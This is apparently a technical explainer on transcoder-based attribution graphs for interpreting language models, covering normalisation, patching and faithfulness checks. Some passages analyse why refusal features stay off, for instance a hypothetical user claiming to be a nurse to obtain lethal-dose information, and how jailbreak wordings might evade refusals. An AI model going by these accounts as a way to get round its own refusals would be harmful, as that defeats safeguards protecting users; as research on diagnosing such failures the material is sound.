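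Returning from transcoders to sparse autoencoders also means that effects through MLP layers may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues tried two alternatives, transcoders for the attention layers and autoencoders on those layers' outputs, but reconstruction errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the results.

Errors also limit the chosen method. In the multiple-choice example, the researchers wanted to know what had activated the "correct answer" features. The graph linked these to features for 1945 and the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. The explanation moved back only one step, from "Haiku attended to B" to "Haiku had marked 1945 as correct".

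Many transformers use rotary embeddings, which make the attention score depend on how far apart two tokens are. Pairs of features also can't account for this effect, because the distance isn't in the residual stream. If a prompt mentioned several aunts, the pairs might not explain why a head attended to the most recent one.

Outsiders have had limited access to these tools. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reproduced the attention method on open models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a different approach, in which OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs. The resulting graphs have separate nodes for a sparse form of attention called Lorsa. They are available for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release to April 2026.

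*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) also measures how features affect Lorsa's attention patterns. The method removes a feature from one side of a head, recomputes the pattern and calculates the KL divergence between the old and new patterns. Unlike a breakdown of one score, this accounts for competition between tokens. But the paper reports the largest effect over a million tokens, so the result shows how much a feature can affect a head rather than how much it did in one reply.

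*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the network further to make its attention sparse. That might make future models easier to examine, but because it changes the network, it can't explain a reply the original network has already written.

### Fixed normalisation

The local replacement model also fixes the normalisation denominators. In networks that subtract the stream's mean before dividing, Mazur and colleagues recompute the mean as usual, because that step is linear.

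A fixed denominator can hide one way a signal is weakened. Suppose the stream has length 10 and includes a refusal signal of length 3. Dividing by 10 leaves the signal at 0.3. If a later layer adds enough unrelated material to bring the stream's length to 30, the signal falls to 0.1. The graph then has a smaller edge from the refusal signal to whatever takes it as input, but no negative edge between the unrelated material and the refusal signal.

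Networks may use this effect routinely. Ameisen and colleagues cite Heimersheim and Turner, who found that the length of the residual stream grows exponentially through the layers of several model families. The 18-layer model shows the same growth. Heimersheim and Turner suggested that a layer can drown out old information by writing new information at a larger scale, instead of deleting the old.

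Fixed denominators also distort predictions about interventions. If an analyst removed the unrelated material, the original network would divide by 10 again and the refusal signal would return to 0.3. The local replacement model would still divide by 30 and predict no change. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two models' responses to interventions, the local model often got the direction of the change roughly right but its size badly wrong. They suspect the fixed denominators are the reason.

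### Refusals that did not occur

An inactive feature has an activation of zero, so all its outgoing edges are zero. The analyst has no reason to trace its inputs either, so leaves it out of the graph. This is a problem when the analyst wants to explain why something didn't happen.

Suppose a user who claims to be a nurse asks a chatbot how much of a drug would be lethal, and the chatbot answers. Suppose also that the transcoder has a "harmful request" feature with a threshold of 2, and that features for lethal doses add 5 to its input while features for medical professionals subtract 4. The total is 1, so the feature stays off. Without the claim to be a nurse, its activation would have been 5. If its weight to the harmful token's logit is −0.8, it would have lowered that logit by 4.

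The graph of the actual reply would contain neither the refusal feature nor the −4 that kept it off. The medical features might appear for some other reason, such as promoting technical vocabulary, and a reader could easily mistake that for their whole role. Both scores would be the same whether the refusal feature had been close to activating or far from it. The graphs explain why a model did one thing but not why it didn't do another, which the joint review lists as an open question.

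An investigator could also trace the first word of a typical refusal, which for Haiku is usually "I", even though the model didn't write it. This could reveal refusal features that were active but too weak to cause a refusal, though not features that were inactive.

### Known names and "can't answer" features

The best-documented case of a suppressed refusal involves a question the model lacks the knowledge to answer, rather than a harmful request. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar, and Haiku's reply was an apology for having no record of him. In the graph, features for sport push Haiku to name one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features active in almost any user-assistant conversation activate this group, so Haiku seems to decline by default. "Unknown name" features add to the effect.

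When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, Haiku answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were weaker or off. The researchers deliberately traced the inputs to these features and found negative edges from features for known people and known answers, which features for Michael Jordan had activated. An ordinary graph of "Basketball" would show how Haiku got from Jordan to the sport, but not how recognising Jordan had suppressed the "can't answer" features.

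The same circuit helps explain a mistake Haiku made when asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-person and known-answer features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku declined to answer. Karpathy's name had apparently activated the known-answer features just because it was familiar.

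The circuit is probably incomplete. Activating "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work needed activations far above the features' normal values.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about separate kinds of harm in its initial training, and that fine-tuning then connects these to general "harmful request" features. If so, refusal of harmful requests isn't on by default, and it can fail either because nothing activated it or because something suppressed it. In a jailbreak they studied, the graph did not show why the refusal features stayed inactive.

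### Contrastive prompt pairs

Nearly all of a CLT's features are off at any token. To find the few inactive ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing two prompts that differ in the relevant respect, as the Jordan and Batkin prompts do. For a harmful reply, the developer would look for a similar request that the model refuses and list the features that are active on that request but not on the original. Some of these should be the missing refusal features.

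The developer can then add those features to the graph of the harmful reply. The edges into an inactive feature follow the usual formula, and their sum shows how far the feature was from its threshold. Comparing these edges with those on the refused prompt shows which inputs changed.

The answer depends on the comparison. In the nurse example, two different changes to the prompt would both lead to a refusal:

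| Prompt | Lethal dose | Medical professional | Intent to harm | Total input | Effect on the harmful logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | +5 | −4 | 0 | 1 (off) | 0 |
| Without the claim to be a nurse | +5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −4 |
| With the claim and a stated wish to poison someone | +5 | −4 | +3 | 4 | −3.2 |

A developer who used the second prompt would conclude that the claim to be a nurse had suppressed the refusal. One who used the third would conclude that the model had answered because the user expressed no harmful intent. Both would be right about this feature, but the first might train the model to be more sceptical of claims about jobs, while the second might train it to refuse such questions even without a stated motive.

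A comparison prompt is less useful if it differs from the original in many ways. If the refused prompt were about building a bomb, most of the differences in features would reflect the change of subject. Features are also harder to match token by token when the prompts have different lengths. The Jordan and Batkin questions avoid both problems because only the surname changes. It would be sensible to try several close comparisons and report all of them, including any in which the model still complied.

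An edge can change between two prompts because the source feature's activation changes or because an attention head attends to it less. If the lethal-dose edge fell from 5 to 1 while the source's activation stayed the same, a change in attention would be the likely cause, and the developer would need pairs of features to explain that change.

The method also can't find features that the transcoder never learned. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in transcoders trained only on pretraining text. With such a transcoder, a developer might compare dozens of prompts and still miss a refusal that the network had suppressed.

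Ameisen and colleagues also suggest switching off active features and looking for inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from turning on. This approach needs no comparison prompt. In the nurse example, removing the medical features would raise the total input from 1 to 5 and reveal the "harmful request" feature. But if a second group of features, perhaps for hospital training, also subtracted 4, the total would start at −3. Removing either group alone would raise it only to 1, and the feature would stay hidden.

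## When the replacement computes the same output differently

Even with no reconstruction error, a transcoder's features might compute the output by different steps than the network uses. A graph can therefore mislead an investigator without leaving anything out.

Sorting programs have the same ambiguity. One might repeatedly swap neighbouring items, while another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Both return the same list, so the result doesn't show which program produced it. Olah (2025) uses sorting to explain the problem of mechanistic faithfulness in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note he asks readers to treat like early remarks at a lab meeting.

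The possibility that a replacement computes the same output differently arose with transcoders, because they stand in for the computation that produces an activation, while a sparse autoencoder only describes what the activation contains.

A per-layer transcoder's computation can differ only so far from the original network's, because the transcoder has to match the network's output after every layer and has only one nonlinear step in which to do it. Similarly, two sorting programs with identical lists in memory after every step would almost have to be the same program. Olah nevertheless built a small example in which a transcoder computes the same output differently. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom to differ because its features can write directly to later layers, skipping those in between.

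### A feature for one repeated input

The "network" in Olah's example is a single layer that takes the absolute value of each input:

y_i = |x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Most inputs are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A faithful transcoder would have two features per input, one for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained on this data with a tanh sparsity penalty like the CLT's learns almost exactly those features.

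Olah then made 5 per cent of the training examples identical. In each of them, the first three inputs were 1 and all the others were 0. The original layer treats this point, p, like any other, but the transcoder learned a special feature for it:

y += p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The feature switches on when the input is p, and it outputs p. The ordinary features for the first three inputs no longer respond to p.

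The sparsity penalty explains why, since a faithful transcoder needs three active features for p and this one needs only one. Made-up weights with λ = 1 and b = 2 show how it could work for inputs between 0 and 1. The ordinary feature for x₁ becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), with matching changes for x₂ and x₃.

| First three inputs | Original output | Substitute's output | Active features if faithful | Active features in the substitute |
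| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The substitute is exact on the repeated point and whenever only one of the three inputs is active. If each input were active 5 per cent of the time, two or more would be active together on only about 0.7 per cent of ordinary examples, so the mistakes in the last two rows would hardly affect the average error.

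To detect such features, Olah compared a feature's contribution in the direction of p with its largest contribution to any one of the three outputs. The special feature contributes 1.73 along p and at most 1 to a single output, so it scores 0.73. An ordinary feature contributes 0.58 along p and 1 to a single output, so it scores zero. He calls the measure crude. When he varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the total score depended on the product of the two, so neither is enough alone.

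Training data for chatbots also contains repeated text, such as stock refusals and jailbreak prompts that users copy from each other. If a transcoder saw one jailbreak often enough, it might learn a feature for the whole prompt. The graph of a harmful reply would then run from that feature to the harmful token, and the developer might block the exact wording. If the network had responded to something more general, such as a fictional setting, a reworded prompt would still work. But networks do memorise some text, and then a feature for the whole prompt would be correct. The developer can't tell from the reconstruction error which case it is.

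### Matching the Jacobian

The example's two layers give the same output at p but respond differently to small changes. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, only the first output of the original layer rises, while all three outputs of the substitute rise because they come from one feature.

A Jacobian is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. At p, the top-left 3×3 block of the original's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while all nine entries of that block are 1 in the substitute's Jacobian.

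Olah suggests adding the difference to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This penalty is the sum of the squared differences between entries, which is 6 in the example even though the outputs match exactly. Calculating whole Jacobians for a real network would take an enormous amount of computation, so Olah picks a random direction v and compares J_MLP v with J_transcoder v. Averaged over many directions, this comparison gives the same penalty up to a constant factor. For v = (1, −1, 0), the original's output changes by (1, −1, 0) per unit step, while the substitute's doesn't change.

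With the Jacobian-matching penalty, the special feature disappeared from Olah's toy transcoder, although the ordinary features for the three inputs were still slightly off. Matching the Jacobian makes sense because, for a ReLU layer, it is a sum of one term per active neuron, each made from that neuron's input and output weights. The sum stays the same if the neurons are reordered, or if a neuron's input weights are doubled and its output weights halved.

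However, a transcoder can satisfy the penalty in the wrong way, by using features with large weights and strongly negative biases. Such a feature can have a steep slope while barely being active, so it improves the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to a penalty on total activation. Olah found that the tanh penalty, which comes closer to counting active features, helps significantly.

A perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's may not be desirable. If the network spreads a concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, activating the concept produces one strong response in the network's Jacobian and about nine weak ones. Olah regards the weak ones as side effects of superposition that a transcoder shouldn't copy. A developer who finds a gap between the Jacobians therefore can't be sure whether the transcoder has the mechanism wrong or has only left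 out these side effects.

Olah's argument is also about a single layer. It doesn't cover a feature that reads at layer 3 and writes at layer 20, where the network may have performed several computations in between.

### Two steps shown as one

Four researchers tested what a CLT does with a computation that takes two layers. They built a network by hand to calculate (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

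e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and d are true and b and c are false, then e and h are 1 and the answer i is 1. If c and d are equal, g and h are both 0, so the sum is at most 1 and i is 0. The residual stream keeps the inputs, the four intermediate values and the answer in separate directions.

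The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight features formed a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four inputs that make the whole expression true. Each wrote the intermediate values to the first layer's output and the final answer directly to the second layer's. The other four detected inputs on which one of the XORs is false and set the matching intermediate values to zero.

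An attribution graph of this CLT would run from the inputs to the lookup features and then to the answer. It would show the intermediate values e, f, g and h as by-products, because nothing in the CLT uses them. The real network cannot compute the answer if these values are erased before the second layer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did have active second-layer features, which took their input from the four intermediate values, as the real neuron does.

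A similar shortcut could hide the important step in a safety investigation. Suppose a chatbot's network first detects that a request mentions a poison and that the user wants to give it to someone, then combines these facts into a representation of intent to harm. A CLT might instead have features for common pairs of words that lead directly to a refusal. If the chatbot complied with an unusually worded request, the graph might contain no feature for intent. The developer couldn't tell from the graph whether the network had missed one of the facts or detected both but failed to combine them.

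### Why extra decoders are nearly free

The sparsity loss makes such shortcuts attractive. Because it charges a CLT feature for the joined length of its decoder vectors, n vectors of length 1 count only as √n, and the tanh function flattens the cost further. For an activation of 1 and c = 1, the costs in units of λ are:

| Layers that receive output | One feature writing to all of them | A separate feature for each |
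| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| 9 | 0.995 | 6.85 |

Writing to eight more layers increases an active feature's sparsity penalty by less than a third. A TopK transcoder has no such penalty, since it only limits the number of active features. The pooled version by Zhuo and colleagues selects features by activation multiplied by joined decoder length, so writing to more layers improves a feature's chance of selection if everything else is equal.

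Lookup-table shortcuts become less practical as the number of XORs grows, because each XOR can be true in two ways and so doubles the number of features the table needs. With ten XORs instead of two, the table would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, while a two-step network like the one above would need 21 neurons. The researchers accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible for bigger problems. If so, a CLT would probably take them mainly for frequent combinations, where a dedicated feature is most useful.

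The researchers suggest two main changes to training but had tested neither. One is to base the penalty on the sum of the decoder vectors' individual lengths, so that writing a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers would count as 9 instead of 3. The other is to let each feature write only to its own layer and the next few. With a limit of five further layers, a CLT for a 36-layer network would have 201 decoder matrices instead of 666. Someone who tried the first change on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers, so fixing the problem may take more than a new penalty formula.

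### Signs of skipped steps in language models

No one knows the true circuits of a language model, so the researchers could only look for side effects of skipping. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using the same procedure and aiming for about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The CLT had many more active features in layer 0 than in later layers, often over three times as many, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The concentration in layer 0 therefore seems to come from the CLT's design, not from GPT-2.

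They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on 60 prompts (45 according to the chart's caption), including memorised passages, handwritten prompts and ordinary internet text. Each layer contributed roughly equally to the top prediction in the per-layer graphs, while nearly all the contribution came from layers 0 and 1 in the CLT graphs. This comparison is less controlled because the two sets of transcoders came from different developers. A CLT should also show somewhat earlier contributions even when it works as intended, since it replaces a chain of copies with the earliest one.

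The most detailed example uses the MIT License, a short text that accompanies much free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The per-layer graph contains two groups of late features here. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they raise the probability of "sell" to nearly 100 per cent.

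The verb-list features also work outside the licence. The researchers generated 20 other prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs. The features were active at the expected places in 11 of these prompts and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing the features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers invented.

The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT. Its graph connected the late features mostly to features in layers 0 and 1, which either identified particular words or were active almost everywhere. An analyst with only the CLT graph would probably conclude that the model had simply memorised the licence, whereas the per-layer graph suggests that the model combines general grammar with a small amount of memorisation.

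The researchers call the evidence from real models indirect and acknowledge that the CLT might be right about the licence and the per-layer transcoders wrong. The steering results make that harder to believe for the verb-list features, because suppressing them changed the verb form, as the per-layer graph implies. But this is one case, and the researchers chose the prompt because they were studying memorisation.

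A developer would need to respond differently depending on which account was correct. If a chatbot reproduced a memorised recipe for a toxin, removing the recipe from the training data might be enough. But if it assembled the recipe from general knowledge of chemistry, it could use the same knowledge to produce other recipes.

Results from a larger network are less extreme. The pooled CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B-Base is most active in the middle layers, as is their JumpReLU CLT. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of active features in the pooled CLT closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct (a correlation of 0.85). The first few layers still had more active features than their low error would justify, with 13.8 in layer 3. The last layers had few active features of their own, because features from earlier layers partly reconstructed their outputs. Zhuo and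 colleagues attribute both patterns to the light penalty on extra decoders.

So the concentration of features in layer 0 of GPT-2 isn't a general property of CLTs. But that doesn't rule out skipped steps in the Qwen model, because a CLT can have many features in the middle layers and still miss the one that matters for a particular reply.

### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

Another researcher objected that a different mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. On this view, the Boolean example is incomplete because the CLT gives the right output for all 16 inputs. A better test would use values other than +1 and −1.

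A hand calculation shows what such a test might find. Suppose the lookup features take the form ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), with the signs changed for each of the four cases. On ordinary inputs, these give exactly the right answer. But when a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original network has e = 2 and its other intermediate values are 0, so i = 2 − 1 = 1. The lookup features are all at or below their thresholds, so the substitute's answer is 0.

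The researchers who built the example welcomed the idea of testing unfamiliar inputs. They thought it might relate to CLTs' poor performance on memorised passages, which they couldn't yet explain. But they didn't accept that faithfulness amounts to correct predictions. Two systems could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. A description of how one works would still be wrong for the other.

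An investigator has practical reasons to agree partly with each view. To predict whether a jailbreak would still work when reworded, the investigator only needs the replacement to match the network's outputs on the new wordings. But a developer who wants to repair the network needs to know the steps it uses, because two mechanisms that give the same output on every possible prompt could still respond differently to a change inside the network, such as removing the intermediate value e.

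### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked which parts of a transcoder correspond to anything in the MLP layer it imitates, and used the network's own neurons for comparison.

The networks they studied have gated MLPs, where a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. They treated the two signs as separate units, kept only the most active units in each layer (between 32 and 128 per token) and set the rest to zero. They then trained a matrix for each layer to correct the result:

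ŷ = W y + b

Here y is the output of the pruned layer. These are the adjusted neurons mentioned earlier, which had lower KL divergence than transcoders despite a much higher reconstruction error. Adding a direct connection from the layer's input reduced that error without improving the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but does not affect the model's behaviour.

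However, the comparison favors the neurons. Their correction was trained with a term for KL divergence itself, and Shabalin and Piotrowski describe no such training for the public transcoders. The neurons might lose some or all of their lead if the transcoders received the same correction.

Their other tests don't depend on this comparison. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both point in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Such features are a minority of those a transcoder learns but account for much of its activity in later layers. These figures are for public transcoders with about 262,000 features, two thirds of the way through each network:

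| Gemma 3 model | Neuron features as a share of all features | Share of feature activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4 billion | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27 billion | 37.1% | 82.8% |

For most of the transcoders tested, neuron features made up about 40 per cent or more of the feature nodes in the last third of an attribution graph's layers. In the first third of the layers, they made up at most a third of the feature nodes. So an investigator reading the later layers of a graph is often looking at the network's own neurons.

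At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The features that match neurons reached the same similarity on their own, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Part of the shortfall from 1 is unavoidable with so few active units, and some of it may be harmless, given Olah's point about superposition. But neither point explains why the features that don't match neurons contribute so little.

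### Training the same transcoder twice

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. If a feature reflects something real in the network, it should appear in both runs. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run had a feature with similar encoder and decoder vectors.

| Type of transcoder | Total features | Recurring features | Neuron features among them |
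| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| TopK | 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| TopK | 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 67,000 | at most 13,000 (about 19%) |

In the largest TopK transcoder, only about 2 per cent of features recurred. Many of the others had hardly changed during training. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder vectors of features that didn't match neurons had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions, compared with near zero for features that did.

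The paper's claim that only neuron features recur is too strong for JumpReLU, where at least 54,000 features recurred without matching any single neuron and most active features had turned well away from their starting directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave these features for future work. This exception matters because Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, as do most of the public transcoders in the study.

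A feature's reappearance after the developer retrains the transcoder doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. Both runs use the same training data, so a feature that memorises a repeated passage could easily appear in both. It is more informative if a feature disappears. If that feature were central to the explanation of a harmful reply, the explanation would depend partly on chance.

Earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a public transcoder that write to the same part of that layer's output, 63 of which closely match neurons. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Removing only the 63 reduced it to 75.2 per cent, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing them along with the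 63 lowered accuracy much further than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 seem to matter once the others are gone.

Nearly all this evidence comes from per-layer transcoders. In a preliminary check of two public CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features resemble individual neurons less when they write more of their output to later layers (correlations of −0.59 to −0.93). They suggest that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the network. But faithful connections could produce the same result, because a CLT feature is meant to combine work that neurons in several layers share and so shouldn't resemble any one of them.

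### What neurons miss

Although neurons reproduce the network's behaviour well, transcoders are still useful for representing narrow concepts, where neurons did much worse in Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests. On 113 general classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or toxic language, single neurons did as well as single transcoder features or better in every model they tested.

Researchers tested 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "public health". For each phrase, they chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the phrase for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. The advantage over neurons depends on the transcoder's training. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 2.6 per cent with an ordinary TopK transcoder and 21.7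 per cent with one trained to learn both general and specific features.

When translating the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons in layer 22 that are relevant to the answer. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy". One transcoder had features that responded specifically to "red", with decoder vectors close to combinations of a few neurons' vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski still aren't sure whether the network itself represents such concepts or the transcoder adds them.

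This complicates investigating a harmful reply, which may depend on a concept as narrow as "lethal dose" or the name of one toxin. A neuron graph would probably spread the concept across units that also respond to unrelated things. A transcoder might represent it with a single readable feature, but that feature could be of the kind that contributed little to the match with the network's Jacobian, so the most useful label in the graph may be on one of its least certain parts.

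Replacements can be tested more cleanly on networks whose mechanism is known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network whose MLP output is by design a sum of a few vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder and a sparse autoencoder should both recover those vectors. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the autoencoder's, and its vectors were 52.6 per cent more similar to the true ones. This supports using transcoders instead of autoencoders. However, the test favours both methods, because the network already has the sparse structure they are designed to find. The figures also only compare the two methods, so the transcoder may still not have found the right vectors.

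### The case for cross-layer transcoders

CLTs are still more convenient for many graphs. Per-layer transcoders may need a chain of nearly identical features where a CLT needs one. If one transcoder in the chain fails to learn the concept, an error node replaces its feature, and the graph can't trace the concept back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs made circuits simpler to interpret, enough in their view to justify the extra training, but they add that per-layer transcoders or even neurons can also give useful insights.

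*Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an independent replication by the interpretability company Goodfire, confirms that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can find interesting structure in a language model with limited human guidance. But Goodfire also saw hints that different sparse replacements may break the same computation into different parts.

On the capital-cities prompt mentioned earlier, the CLT's average path was 1.4 steps shorter, but we can't tell from path length alone whether its graph is a better explanation. It is better if the missing steps were copies of features that the CLT had merged. But if one of them was a real intermediate result, such as identifying the country before recalling its capital, the shorter graph has lost part of the mechanism.

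The directions in which two layers write can help show whether the later layer reinforces the earlier one or carries out the second step of a computation. If both write in the same direction, the later layer is probably strengthening what is already there. If the directions are unrelated and the later layer needs the earlier output as its input, the network is computing in two steps. An investigator can test this in the original network by blocking what the later layer receives from the earlier one. This should do little damage if the layers only reinforce each other, but it should make a two-step computation fail.

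The developer could therefore trace the same token of a harmful reply with both a CLT and per-layer transcoders, and look for intermediate features that appear in only one graph. If the per-layer graph has a feature for intent to harm and the CLT graph doesn't, suppressing that feature in the original network would show whether the reply depends on it.

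## Testing a graph by intervening in the original network

Each path in an attribution graph is a hypothesis, such as "feature A activates feature B, which makes token X more likely". An investigator can test it by changing A in the original network and measuring the effect on B, later features and the token's probability. Making the change in the local replacement model would not test the hypothesis because, as Mazur and colleagues point out, the graph comes from that model and so agrees with it by definition. Lindsey and colleagues also treat graphs as hypotheses to check and refine with interventions.

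The original network has neurons rather than transcoder features, so the investigator cannot switch off feature A directly. Instead, they add A's decoder vectors to the MLP layers' outputs, or subtract them, which changes the residual stream. They then measure feature B by applying its encoder to the changed stream.

### Constrained patching

A CLT feature writes to the outputs of many layers, and changing all of them as the network runs could count the same effect twice. Suppose feature A adds 2 units of some signal to layer 2's output and 3 units to layer 3's. In the original network, layer 3 might produce its 3 units only because it receives the 2 from layer 2. Subtracting the 2 units would then stop layer 3 from producing its 3, and also subtracting 3 units from layer 3's output would leave it at −3 instead of 0.

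Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, which has four steps:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers and a steering factor M, the number by which to multiply the feature's activation.
3. Calculate a new output for each layer ℓ in the range: y′(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) a d(ℓ). Here y(ℓ) is the recorded output, a is the feature's activation and d(ℓ) is its decoder vector for that layer.
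4. Hold those layers at the new outputs, keep the recorded attention patterns, and let the MLP layers after the range respond normally.

A factor of 0 removes the feature's contribution. A factor of −1 subtracts the contribution twice, and −5 subtracts it six times.

Constrained patching can detect effects in layers after the range but blocks most of those inside it. If the range covers layers 1 to 5 and A activates a feature in layer 3, the investigator can see that feature weaken. But they can't see how layers 4 and 5 would have responded, because the outputs of those layers are fixed. A shorter range leaves out some of what A writes, while a range covering the whole network would fix every MLP output and leave nothing to test.

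### Iterative patching

Iterative patching recalculates the features inside the range, so a change in A can alter a feature in layer 3, which can then alter others in layers 4 and 5. However, these effects come from the transcoder rather than the network's own neurons. If the transcoder reaches the answer by different steps than the network, the investigator can't detect this from the results inside the range. Repeatedly converting the stream into features and back also adds errors that can cascade.

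Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it limits indirect effects. According to Hanna and colleagues, the *circuit-tracer* library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option. Anyone reporting a test made with the library should say which method they used. With attention patterns fixed, neither method can detect effects that depend on a change in where a head attends.

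### Why direct edges nearly always pass

Suppose the edge from A to B is 4 and B's other inputs add up to 2, for a total of 6. If the investigator uses constrained patching with a range that ends at B's layer, a steering factor of 0 must reduce B's input to 2, and a factor of −1 must reduce it to −2 (ignoring any change in normalisation). The investigator could calculate both values from the graph without running the network, because B's input is a linear function of the stream and only A's contribution has changed.

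Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with fixed attention are almost guaranteed to confirm direct edges, and are guaranteed to with this choice of range. The experiments can meaningfully test only indirect effects. If the graph shows B activating C, then weakening B should weaken C. In the original network, this happens only if the neurons around B's layer stop writing what B's decoder would have written.

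| B | C | Token X | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| weaker | weaker | less likely | consistent with a path from A through B and C |
| weaker | unchanged | less likely | A matters, but probably by another route |
| weaker | unchanged | unchanged | no support for the path beyond B |

The last result doesn't prove the graph is wrong, since features that were inactive at first might switch on and compensate for the change.

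A graph also implies that some features should not change when others are suppressed. In the Michael Jordan graph, one path runs from Jordan to basketball and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but a smaller effect on the features on the other path, as expected if the two paths are parallel. This is better evidence than a fall in the logit alone, because an intervention that simply disrupted the network would probably have weakened the features on both paths.

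### How well graphs predict the effects of interventions

Case studies show that some paths pass the test, but not what fraction of paths do. Ameisen and colleagues therefore switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. They used constrained patching from each feature's own layer to two layers later, a choice they call arbitrary. They then compared each effect with the switched-off feature's influence on the later feature in the graph.

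The average Spearman correlation between influence and effect size was 0.72. A value of 1 would mean that ranking by influence gave the same order as ranking by effect size. Squaring 0.72 gives 0.52, so influence accounts for about half the variation in the effect ranks. In the three plotted examples, few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

The correlation is encouraging, but it includes direct connections that were almost certain to pass the test, and Ameisen and colleagues don't give a separate correlation for knock-on effects. They also used absolute values, because influence has no sign, so a feature that the graph shows promoting another could suppress it in the network without lowering the correlation.

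A related test, again on 20 prompts, measured how much switching off each feature changed the network's next-token probabilities. A feature's influence on the logit predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the logit did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. This supports using influence to choose which nodes to keep in a pruned graph.

### Errors in direction and size

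Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change at one token position in this model and in the original network, with attention fixed, and compared how the two residual streams changed in later layers. Each change either altered a feature's activity or added a random direction or a feature's encoder vector.

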